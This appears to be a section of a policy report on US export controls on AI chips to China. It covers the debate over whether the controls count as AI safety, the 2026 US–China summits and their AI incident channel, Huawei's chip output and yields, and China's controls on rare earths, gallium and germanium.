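Silicon Ranch agrees that these mistakes happen and traces them to an attractive argument that ignores who gets to keep the technology. According to this argument, everyone should support export controls because everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, the risk grows as more people get access to powerful AI, and the controls limit that access. But an American and a Chinese researcher may agree that fewer people should have powerful AI and still disagree about which people. The reply concludes that the controls count as safety because they reduce risk, but that Americans should expect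 Chinese colleagues to oppose them.

The disagreement is partly about what the label "AI safety" is for. The reply applies it to anything that makes a disaster less likely, and would also include protection against human rights abuses. Qian is concerned with what happens when people use the term in front of a Chinese audience. Presenting a policy to that audience as AI safety could be a bad idea even if the policy reduces risk.

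The reply also gives fairly little support for its claim that the controls reduce risk. It mostly assumes that fewer well-equipped developers means less danger, and does not examine whether rivalry makes the remaining developers more reckless. It concedes that current leading models seem well below a dangerous level, and that stopping Chinese companies from building them therefore hampers engagement unnecessarily. The hacking abilities of Mythos make that concession harder to accept. Instead, the reply suggests banning chip sales but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented computing, with monitoring for dangerous uses. BIS has since done nearly the opposite, allowing some H200 sales and restricting large rentals.

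Silicon Ranch suggests that controls and cooperation can coexist because different organisations work on each. The US government and RAND, an American research institute, work on the controls, while others, such as Concordia AI and the American testing group METR, talk to Chinese developers. Chinese researchers may trust the second group even if they resent the first. But the two groups are not entirely separate, and a Chinese researcher who looks into their funding will find the connection. Transformer reports that a foundation concerned with global catastrophes funded both RAND and CSET, whose staff helped shape the controls, and Anthropic campaigns for stricter controls while publishing safety research.

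The reply also compares AI to nuclear weapons. It argues that the best policy is to stop their spread while cooperating on matters such as reactor safety, and that stopping the spread alone is still better than diplomacy alone. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* also raises the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a possible model for AI talks. But the treaty promised countries that joined without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power, and it committed the nuclear states to negotiate on disarmament. China agreed to no such bargain over chips and received no promise that American companies would limit themselves.

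The controls have not stopped Chinese experts from taking AI risk seriously. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes concern among leading scientists, including the heads of two state-backed laboratories, and calls it silly to assume that China has no such discussion. In 2025, with the controls in force, Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks gained a national body on the subject, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a significant victory for them and said it showed how foreign ideas about AI safety can spread into a different political system.

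Some Chinese readers can separate a safety argument from its author's views on chips. In January 2026, a popular account on the Chinese platform WeChat published a faithful summary of Dario Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI and described him as "gentle and elegant", according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Amodei is one of the best-known supporters of the controls, and the essay is harsh about the Chinese Communist Party. His reception is evidence against the view that supporting the controls ruins a person's credibility in China. But reading an essay requires little trust. Trust matters more when a Chinese laboratory has to decide whether to tell an American one about a dangerous test result, and the public would not see a decision to keep quiet.

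### The summits of 2026

Export controls do not make cooperation on AI impossible. The two governments were discussing it even before 2026. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the October 2025 summit in South Korea, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the countries could work together, alongside telecom fraud and infectious diseases.

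Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026 before December. At their May summit in Beijing, they set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) attributes an agreement to improve communication about AI risks to the May and September meetings together, but the specific commitments on AI came in September.

At the September summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's account of the meeting also included the channel. The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents attacked computers in China and Chinese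 officials had to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack.

Trump limited expectations the same weekend by telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the four to eight months in most measurements, and cited that lead as a reason not to open American technology to China. Amodei had hoped that a lead would give the United States room to be careful, but at least in these remarks, Trump treated it as something to protect.

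The November summit in Shenzhen took place on the 19th, three days after BIS announced its new rule on rented computing and the day the rule took effect. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug. The Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, and Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they could not settle immediately, to keep conflicts from escalating.

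The leaders and their officials described the results on AI in different ways:

| Who | What they said about AI |
|---|---|
| Xi, according to the state news agency Xinhua | The countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | The leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI |
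| Trump | It is good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but the leaders did not define them |

The first two statements come from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), and Trump's comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi's and Bessent's statements overlap, but Xi's covers AI in general while Bessent's covers only military decisions. Trump also said the same day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI.

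The firmest result of the year is the agreement to set up an incident channel, which both governments announced. The dialogue has a name and a purpose, but it may amount to little so far. The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and leaders rarely discuss technical detail at summits. The guardrails have been announced, but nobody has said what they would require. None of these statements limits the size of a training run, requires a safety test or allows either country to inspect the other's data centres.

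The summits disprove the claim that China will not discuss AI safety while the controls exist, but they don't show that the controls are harmless, because the talks might have gone further without them. Washington had also loosened its policy before the talks by allowing H200 sales and pausing the expansion of its control list. The November rule was the first major tightening since then, and it came too close to the Shenzhen summit for its full effect to show there.

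China also had reasons to be friendly that had little to do with AI safety. An economist quoted by The Straits Times said Beijing needed to stop a spiral of further export controls and saw Trump as its best option for doing so. If she is right, the controls helped bring China into talks. But a government that comes to talk about chips may agree to vague language on safety to keep the meeting pleasant, then lose interest once it gets what it wants or gives up hope of getting it.

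The controls also limit what American experts can usefully offer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that some safety knowledge could help Chinese developers who are short of chips build more efficient systems, and that more controllable AI might encourage them to use it for riskier purposes. RAND compares this to the American decision not to give Pakistan the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for fear that Pakistan would then feel safer keeping its weapons ready to fire. An incident channel avoids this problem because it can carry warnings without transferring technology, which may be one reason the two governments could agree on it.

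## Do the controls speed up China's own chip production?

China is building its own AI chip industry, which threatens the American lead in compute and the reach of American tools. People disagree about how much of that industry China would have built without the controls, and how soon it can replace the products the controls block.

### How denial can create an industry

Chinese chip designers once had to persuade customers to give up Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with better software. After BIS blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips in China, designers such as Huawei and Cambricon only had to compete with the weaker chips Nvidia could still sell there. The orders they won help pay for their next designs. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* reports that Moore Threads, a Beijing chip company, expected its revenue for the first half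 of 2026 to grow by as much as 149 per cent. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives planned to raise the local share of their AI chip spending from 30 to 46 per cent within a year.

The Chinese government also supports domestic chipmakers with subsidies and guaranteed demand. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, state-backed computing centres must use local chips, and subsidies cover up to half of their power bills. Cheap electricity helps Chinese chip designers because their chips are less efficient and use more power to do the same work.

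Companies also learn by producing. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's software improved partly because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and exposed its faults. Chinese developers who are short of chips could do the same for Huawei's software, though Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun.

### What Chinese chipmakers still lack

SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to work without extreme ultraviolet lithography, so it uses older machines to expose the same layer of a chip several times, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI expects SMIC not to get past the 5-nanometre generation this decade. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer (the silicon disc that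 chips are made on) into finished Huawei Ascend AI chips. TSMC takes about three months for similar work.

SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls steeply with size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

**Yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area in square millimetres)**

Epoch AI gives an example that assumes 70 per cent of Huawei's phone chips work, at 137 square millimetres each. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of dies would work at 800 square millimetres, slightly smaller than an H100's. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the same calculation gives them a yield of 18 per cent. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, for which the yield would be 35 per cent. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably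 shrank the dies to improve yields. Because the 70 per cent is assumed, these figures show the effect of die size and are not measurements of SMIC's factories. Morgan Stanley expects yields on China's advanced processes to reach about 50 per cent by 2030, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI sau 4 năm*.

High-bandwidth memory is scarcer still. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce its own. Huawei has therefore split the Ascend 950 into two products. One is for reading a user's prompt, which mostly takes arithmetic, and uses slower, more plentiful memory, while the other is for writing the answer and uses the scarce high-bandwidth memory.

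Huawei's programming tools are also years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Denying China Nvidia's chips may help fix this weakness, because it pushes more developers onto Huawei's. It does nothing comparable for memory or lithography, where Chinese firms need machines that few companies can build.

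### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It built the estimate from the memory Huawei can obtain:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, which Chinese suppliers can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stacks stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
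| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

A third of these chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei either can't replace or has to smuggle. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

The chips are also weak. An Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI compares companies by converting their chips into the number of H100s that would match their speed. On that measure, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei at 1 to 2 per cent of total US output, according to testimony published by the Hudson Institute. This estimate is lower partly because it compares Huawei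 with all US production rather than Nvidia's alone.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans systems of up to 8,192. This uses up chips that are already scarce. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* puts the price of one CloudMatrix at $8 million, which is too much for smaller developers.

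Several counts put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, but US officials had said it could make no more than about 200,000 that year. Imported dies may explain much of the gap. The Decoder, summarising research by SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei had got round the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. Much of the apparent growth in Chinese production in 2024 and 2025 therefore came from dies made in Taiwan.

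Other Chinese designers are much smaller than Huawei and compete with it for the same factory space. The research firm IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 572,000 of them from Huawei, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 per cent of the market, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's chip unit 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent. Cambricon's share is about 100,000 chips, well behind the pace needed to meet its target for the year, which Tom's Hardware reports as 500,000.

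China's future output of AI chips depends mainly on the memory maker CXMT. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT will raise its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even then, using Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but more than four times all the computing power that Chinese companies had in early 2026, including rented chips. China could therefore make enough chips to train dangerous models even if it remained far behind.

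### Forecasts of near self-sufficiency

Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, according to IDC figures cited in *Huawei потеснила Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-процессоров* (Многословный, 2026). It was 34 per cent in the first half of 2026.

The clearest source for predictions of near self-sufficiency by 2028 is a report that the Swiss bank UBS published on 24 November 2026. UBS forecasts that Chinese AI chips will hold 83 per cent of the Chinese market in 2027 and 88 per cent in 2028, according to World Journal's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects almost as high a share in 2026. Morgan Stanley is more cautious.

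| Who counted or forecast | Period | Chinese suppliers' share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, count | 2025 | 41% | World Journal |
| IDC, count | First half of 2026 | About 64% | World Journal |
| TrendForce, forecast for high-end chips | 2026 | Nearly 90% | Tom's Hardware |
| UBS, forecast | 2028 | 88% | World Journal |
| Morgan Stanley, forecast of March 2026 | 2030 | 76% | VnEconomy |
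| Morgan Stanley, forecast cited in August 2026 | 2030 | 70% | The Business Times |

TrendForce and IDC can't both be right about 2026 if they are counting the same chips. Chinese suppliers had 64 per cent of the market in the first half. If total shipments grow as IDC expects, they would need more than the whole market in the second half to reach TrendForce's 90 per cent for the year. TrendForce may be leaving out cheaper Nvidia chips or smuggled ones. As recently as December 2025, it forecast only 50 per cent. Chinese factories can't have improved that much in a few months, so the revision mostly reflects the loss of American supply.

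A high market share doesn't mean buyers have enough chips. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship 83 per cent more high-end chips in 2026 while their share doubles from 45 to 90 per cent. If so, the whole market would shrink by about 8 per cent (0.45 × 1.83 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.92).

Even a market made up entirely of Chinese brands could depend on foreign memory and machines. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will be only 66 per cent self-sufficient in advanced chipmaking by 2035.

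Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC put Nvidia about 100,000 chips ahead in the first half of the year, but did not say whether it had counted smuggled chips. Xu could be right about legal sales, or about the months since June.

### China's own limits on American chips

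The Chinese government is also keeping Nvidia out. In August 2025, Chinese authorities advised companies against using Nvidia's H20, especially in government work, and told data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers. The next month, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the US rules. Some companies had planned to buy tens of thousands.

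PC Gamer's *AI space race intensifies as China draws line in the sand* describes new guidance for data centres with state funding, which Reuters reported in November 2025. The guidance required new projects to use only Chinese AI chips, and sites less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips already installed. Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance covered the whole country.

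China tightened its limits on chip imports in 2026. Chinese companies needed Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed, and Beijing ordered them to look for alternatives. It also planned to spend 2 trillion yuan, about $295 billion, on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80 per cent of the technology. By early November, Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times.

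The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the shipment alone had about two thirds as much computing power as all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Chinese government may have held it back to gain leverage in negotiations. But it was willing to leave its AI companies short of computing power for a time, which suggests it highly values protecting Chinese chipmakers.

### What would have happened without the controls

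China planned to replace American chips before the United States imposed the controls. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, Gregory Allen cites the more than $100 billion in chip subsidies that China announced in 2014. A year later, the industrial policy Made in China 2025 set the goal of replacing imported chips in key industries. Allen concludes that there was no realistic chance of persuading China to change course. If he is right, the United States lost little by imposing the controls, because China would have built its own industry anyway.

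The opposing account is that China already planned to make its own chips, but the controls led companies to order them. Spending, timing and companies' purchases can help distinguish the two accounts.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have increased China's spending on chips. Large subsidies came before the controls, as Allen argues, and the growth since 2022 could be due to the controls or to rising demand for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip controls, and companies everywhere began buying more AI chips. China would probably have increased its chip spending in those years even without the controls.

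The timing only partly supports Allen's argument. He writes that China "doubled down" after the first Trump administration's trade war and its sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. Substitution was therefore well under way before October 2022, but earlier American restrictions had sped it up. *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) cites Chinese industry sources who said the trend had been building for years.

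Purchases are the best evidence that the controls mattered. Allen cites a study of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified American products. Five years after the launch of Made in China 2025, even the armed forces were not buying the Chinese chips it was meant to promote. Nvidia still had 95 per cent of the market in 2022 and lost much of it over the next three years. The government had wanted customers to switch to Chinese chips all along, but most did so only when the better chips became hard to get.

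Unlike earlier falls, the latest fall in Nvidia's share came from China's own limits, which kept out most of the chips that the US had allowed again. US policy still contributed indirectly, because its reversals had made Nvidia look unreliable.

The research firm Bernstein expected Huawei to have 45 to 48 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026 if sales of Nvidia's H200 went ahead, and 55 to 60 per cent if they did not, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. It expected Nvidia to have 30 to 35 per cent with H200 sales and 8 per cent without them.

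Those shares are possible even if Huawei sells no extra chips. Suppose the market with H200s is worth 100, with 32 going to Nvidia, 46 to Huawei and 22 to others. If Nvidia's sales fall to 6 and nobody else's change, the market shrinks to 74 and Huawei's share rises to 62 per cent. Huawei would gain share because Nvidia sold less, and Chinese developers would end up with fewer chips.

SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity in late 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting over a year for the latest chips. When factories are this full, more orders can't produce more chips, though they can raise profits and pay for new factories. The controls have probably brought forward Chinese demand for domestic chips, and work on software, by several years, but so far they have had much less effect on the number of chips China can make.

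Critics of the controls think Chinese companies are adapting more than this suggests. Chatham House treats DeepSeek's efficient models and Huawei's 2023 phone as rational responses to scarcity, and expects developers to find a way around any single chokepoint. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei has kept improving, but concludes that the controls have made its progress harder, slower and more expensive. Both can be right, because developers can use chips more efficiently and still have fewer of them than they would without the controls.

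### Controls on chips and controls on machines

Banning the sale of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei customers, but banning lithography machines and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. The October 2022 rules had both effects. Allen judged that the Chinese designers Cambricon and Biren had been perhaps a year behind Nvidia in design before the rules cut them off from advanced foundries.

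If the United States had restricted only chips, Huawei could have bought the best chipmaking machines and expanded to meet the new demand. Chinese developers would probably have kept buying Nvidia's chips if only the machines had been restricted, while Huawei struggled to make competitive ones. Someone mainly worried about China replacing American chips with its own might therefore prefer to sell it chips and withhold the machines. This is now harder because China limits imports, so US permission no longer guarantees a sale.

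Controls on chipmaking machines also encourage substitution, because Chinese factories that can't buy foreign tools turn to Chinese toolmakers. Replacing foreign tools takes longer than replacing foreign chips, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

Chinese companies also focus their research on methods that use tools they can still buy. Huawei plans to get round SMIC's limits by stacking layers of circuits on top of each other, which it calls LogicFolding. Factories join the layers with bonding machines, most of which the export controls do not cover. Besi, a leading maker of one type, earned about 27 per cent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Huawei has begun with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and does not expect to use the method in an AI chip until 2030. Stricter controls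 on bonding machines would slow Huawei down, but would also create customers for the Chinese toolmaker Naura, which unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026.

### The shrinking reach of American tools

The licence files, customer checks and location checks that a safety regulator might inherit depend on American control over the chips. BIS claims some authority over Chinese-made chips too. It warned in May 2025 that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking US law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to design or make them. But BIS has no sales records for those chips and can't require Huawei to build in a location check.

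A simple example shows how substitution shrinks the part that American officials can trace. Suppose Chinese companies have 100 units of computing power, of which 20 come from Chinese chips and 80 from American ones, and that smugglers supplied a quarter of the American chips. The Chinese share then rises to 60 per cent, and smugglers still supply a quarter of the rest:

| | Start | Chinese share rises, same total | Chinese share rises, total triples |
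|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| Smuggled American chips | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Traceable American chips | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Traceable share | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The traceable share falls by half in both cases. If the total triples, officials can trace more computing power than before, but the part they can't trace grows from 40 units to 210. The growth in the untraceable part matters more to anyone trying to rule out a large hidden training run.

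ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips already supplied about 904,000 of these, or 32 per cent. Legal imports supplied another 460,000, smuggled chips 452,000 and chips rented abroad about a million. American officials could in principle trace the legal imports and the rented chips, which made up just over half of the total. The traceable share may be lower, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

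Rented chips are the largest traceable part, and the November 2026 rule may shrink it. The Institute for Progress had expected Chinese companies' rented computing to grow from about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested that leaving rentals open might be strategically useful, because it let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it leverage for later. Under the new rule, BIS will get better records of the rentals it licenses, but Chinese companies that can't get a licence have another reason to buy from Huawei.

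US policy tools may keep their reach over the largest models for longer than Chinese chips' overall market share suggests. The title of Li (2026), *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, indicates that Chinese chips have spread faster in other kinds of work than in training the most advanced models. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports that a former OpenAI researcher claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. If he is right, many of these American chips may be smuggled or rented through intermediaries, so officials would still have trouble finding them.

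Outsiders have no access to Chinese factories, so they estimate output from machines, materials and company reports. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC alone could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley estimated about 8,000 for all of China that year, although the bank may have counted only wafers for AI chips. At the 35 per cent yield in the earlier example, 1,000 wafers would hold enough working dies for roughly 25,000 Ascend 950s, if Huawei had enough memory for them. Those chips would match about 12,500 H100s, which at full theoretical speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. An estimate that is 1,000 wafers too low for a single month could therefore leave out enough chips to train a model at the scale the AI Diffusion Rule tried to control.

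## China's controls on rare earths, gallium and germanium

China has answered American chip controls with its own export controls on materials that American factories need. Chinese companies refine nearly all the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, and other countries could not quickly replace that supply. The US government has already suspended one of its export rules in return for access to rare earths. If Washington makes that kind of trade often, chip controls may not last long enough to help with AI safety.

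### What the materials do

Gallium is a soft metal that manufacturers combine with arsenic or nitrogen to make semiconductors. These semiconductors handle light, high frequencies and high power better than silicon, so engineers use them in lasers, radar and satellite equipment. Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, that integrated circuits account for 73 per cent of American gallium consumption, and devices such as lasers, LEDs and light sensors for 26 per cent. Gallium semiconductors have no effective substitute in many defence uses.

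Germanium lets infrared light through, so it is useful for night-vision lenses. Makers of optical fibre add it to the glass core to keep light from leaking out. USGS's *Germanium* (2024) also lists electronics and solar cells among the element's main uses.

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Their most important use is in permanent magnets, which keep their magnetism without an electric current. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help a magnet stay strong when it gets hot, as it does in an electric car's motor or a missile.

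An AI processor is mostly silicon and contains very little of any of these materials:

| Material | Role in an AI processor | Role around it | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Little or none | Lasers in optical links, some power supplies | 99% of primary production |
| Germanium | Small amounts in some transistors | Optical fibre between servers | Largest producer, share uncertain |
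| Rare earths | Traces at most | Motors, coatings and polishing powders in chip factories | Over 90% of refining |

Chipmaking uses rare earths more in the factory than in the chips themselves. Yttrium oxide protects the inside of the machines that etch circuits, cerium oxide polishes wafers, and rare-earth magnets drive the motors that move wafers into position. A chip factory with spare parts in stock could keep working for a while, so a Chinese cut-off would probably stop some car plants before it reduced the supply of AI chips. China can use the minerals to pressure the American economy, but not to block AI computing directly.

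### Why refining matters more than ore

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground. China's share of production grows at each step from ore to magnet. Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*, a Romanian summary of a BBC report, puts China's share of mining at about 69 per cent and its reserves at 44 million tonnes, four times those of Brazil, its nearest competitor. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts China's share of refining at more than 90 per cent. The International Energy Agency, as cited by Antena 3, estimates that China makes 94 per cent of permanent magnets.

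Rare earths are hard to refine because they are chemically similar. Refiners dissolve the ore and pass it through a long series of solvent tanks to separate the elements, a process that also produces a lot of toxic waste. China built up the plants and skills over 30 years, and no other country can do the work as cheaply. Trade figures understate the dependence on China. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that compounds and metals the United States imported from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia started as materials from Australia, China and elsewhere.

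The gap between ore and refining is even wider for gallium. Companies recover it mainly while processing bauxite, an aluminium ore that contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. The United States consumed about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, the amount contained in about 380,000 tonnes of bauxite. A large alumina refinery processes several million tonnes of bauxite a year, so one refinery outside China could in principle meet all US demand.

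Aluminium companies outside China have had little reason to build the extra equipment. World gallium production was about 900,000 kilograms in 2025, according to Schnebele, which would be worth only about $520 million at the average US import price of $580 per kilogram. Chinese producers could also have made nearly twice as much as they did, and that spare capacity would worry any new competitor. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped between 2013 and 2016, and the United States has made no primary gallium since 1987.

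### From licences to a ban

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, ten months after the first US controls on AI chips. Exporters had to show that each shipment was for a committed use, which made it hard for foreign buyers to build up stocks. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that the price of gallium in China rose 75 per cent, from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. The average US import price changed much less, from $432 in 2022 to $439 in 2024.

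In December 2024, after the Biden administration extended the chip controls to high-bandwidth memory, China generally prohibited exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as industrial diamonds. Antimony's uses include ammunition and special alloys. China also began checking graphite sales to the United States more strictly, and banned exports of all dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

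The gallium ban didn't stop gallium from reaching the United States. American imports of the metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, although the ban lasted until November. Producers outside China made only about 9,000 kilograms of primary gallium that year, so the rest must have come from recycled scrap, existing stocks or Chinese metal that passed through other countries. Nobody has published the proportions. The metal would have been easy to smuggle, since a year's imports would fit in about one lorry. The disruption still raised the average import price by about 30 per cent.

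Germanium was harder to replace. US imports of the metal fell by 67 per cent in 2025, according to TrueSource Metals, a metals information site that cites the USGS. Imports of germanium dioxide, a compound that companies can refine into the metal, rose by 55 per cent to an estimated 17,000 kilograms. The extra dioxide may have made up for part of the loss, but buyers were probably importing it early to avoid possible tariffs on Canadian goods, according to USGS's *Germanium* (2026).

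### Rare earths and foreign-made goods

China's rare earth controls did more immediate damage. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, to any country. Ford soon had to close its Chicago factory because it had run out of rare earth magnets. Ford's chief executive told Bloomberg that the company was living "hand to mouth".

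Chip controls work much more slowly than mineral controls. A Chinese AI company that loses access to new Nvidia chips can keep using its old ones, while a car factory without magnets stops at once and its workers complain to their representatives in Washington. *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, says the mineral controls helped make the US government back down in the 2025 trade war.

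In October 2025 China announced controls on five more rare earths, some processing equipment, and certain battery and graphite materials. It also claimed authority over some foreign-made goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. A Japanese company selling magnets to a German carmaker, for example, could have needed Beijing's permission if Chinese dysprosium made up 0.1 per cent of the magnets' value. The rules also covered rare earth products that foreign companies made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology.

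The technology provision closely resembles the US foreign direct product rule. The 0.1 per cent test is more like another US rule, which covers foreign goods containing a certain share of controlled American parts, though the usual limit there is 25 per cent. Chinese officials were also to review applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer, or for developing AI with potential military uses.

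China would have had trouble enforcing these rules abroad. Foreign magnet makers melt metals from several suppliers together, so it is hard to tell from a finished magnet where its dysprosium came from. Chinese officials would have had to rely on paperwork and on companies' fear of losing their supply, much as BIS relies on foreign chipmakers' need for American tools. China suspended the October rules about a month after announcing them, so officials never had to test these methods fully.

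### The truce and the affiliates rule

On 30 September 2025, nine days before China's October announcement, BIS had published a rule to stop companies on its Entity List from buying restricted goods through subsidiaries. Under this affiliates rule, a company faced the same restrictions as its listed owners if they held at least 50 per cent of it. BIS added their holdings together, so a company was restricted if two listed companies each owned 25 per cent of it, even if it was not on any list itself. The rule did not cover a separate firm that merely had the same owners as a listed company, unless those owners were listed too.

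Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed to pause both sets of measures. China suspended its October rules for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, after which it would return automatically. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare companies 245 licence applications. That figure probably understates the trade involved, because few sellers apply for a licence that BIS usually refuses.

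In September 2026 the two governments extended their truce to 10 January 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Both carried out the extension on 9 November. China kept its October 2025 rules on hold for two more months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension of the affiliates rule to 10 January.

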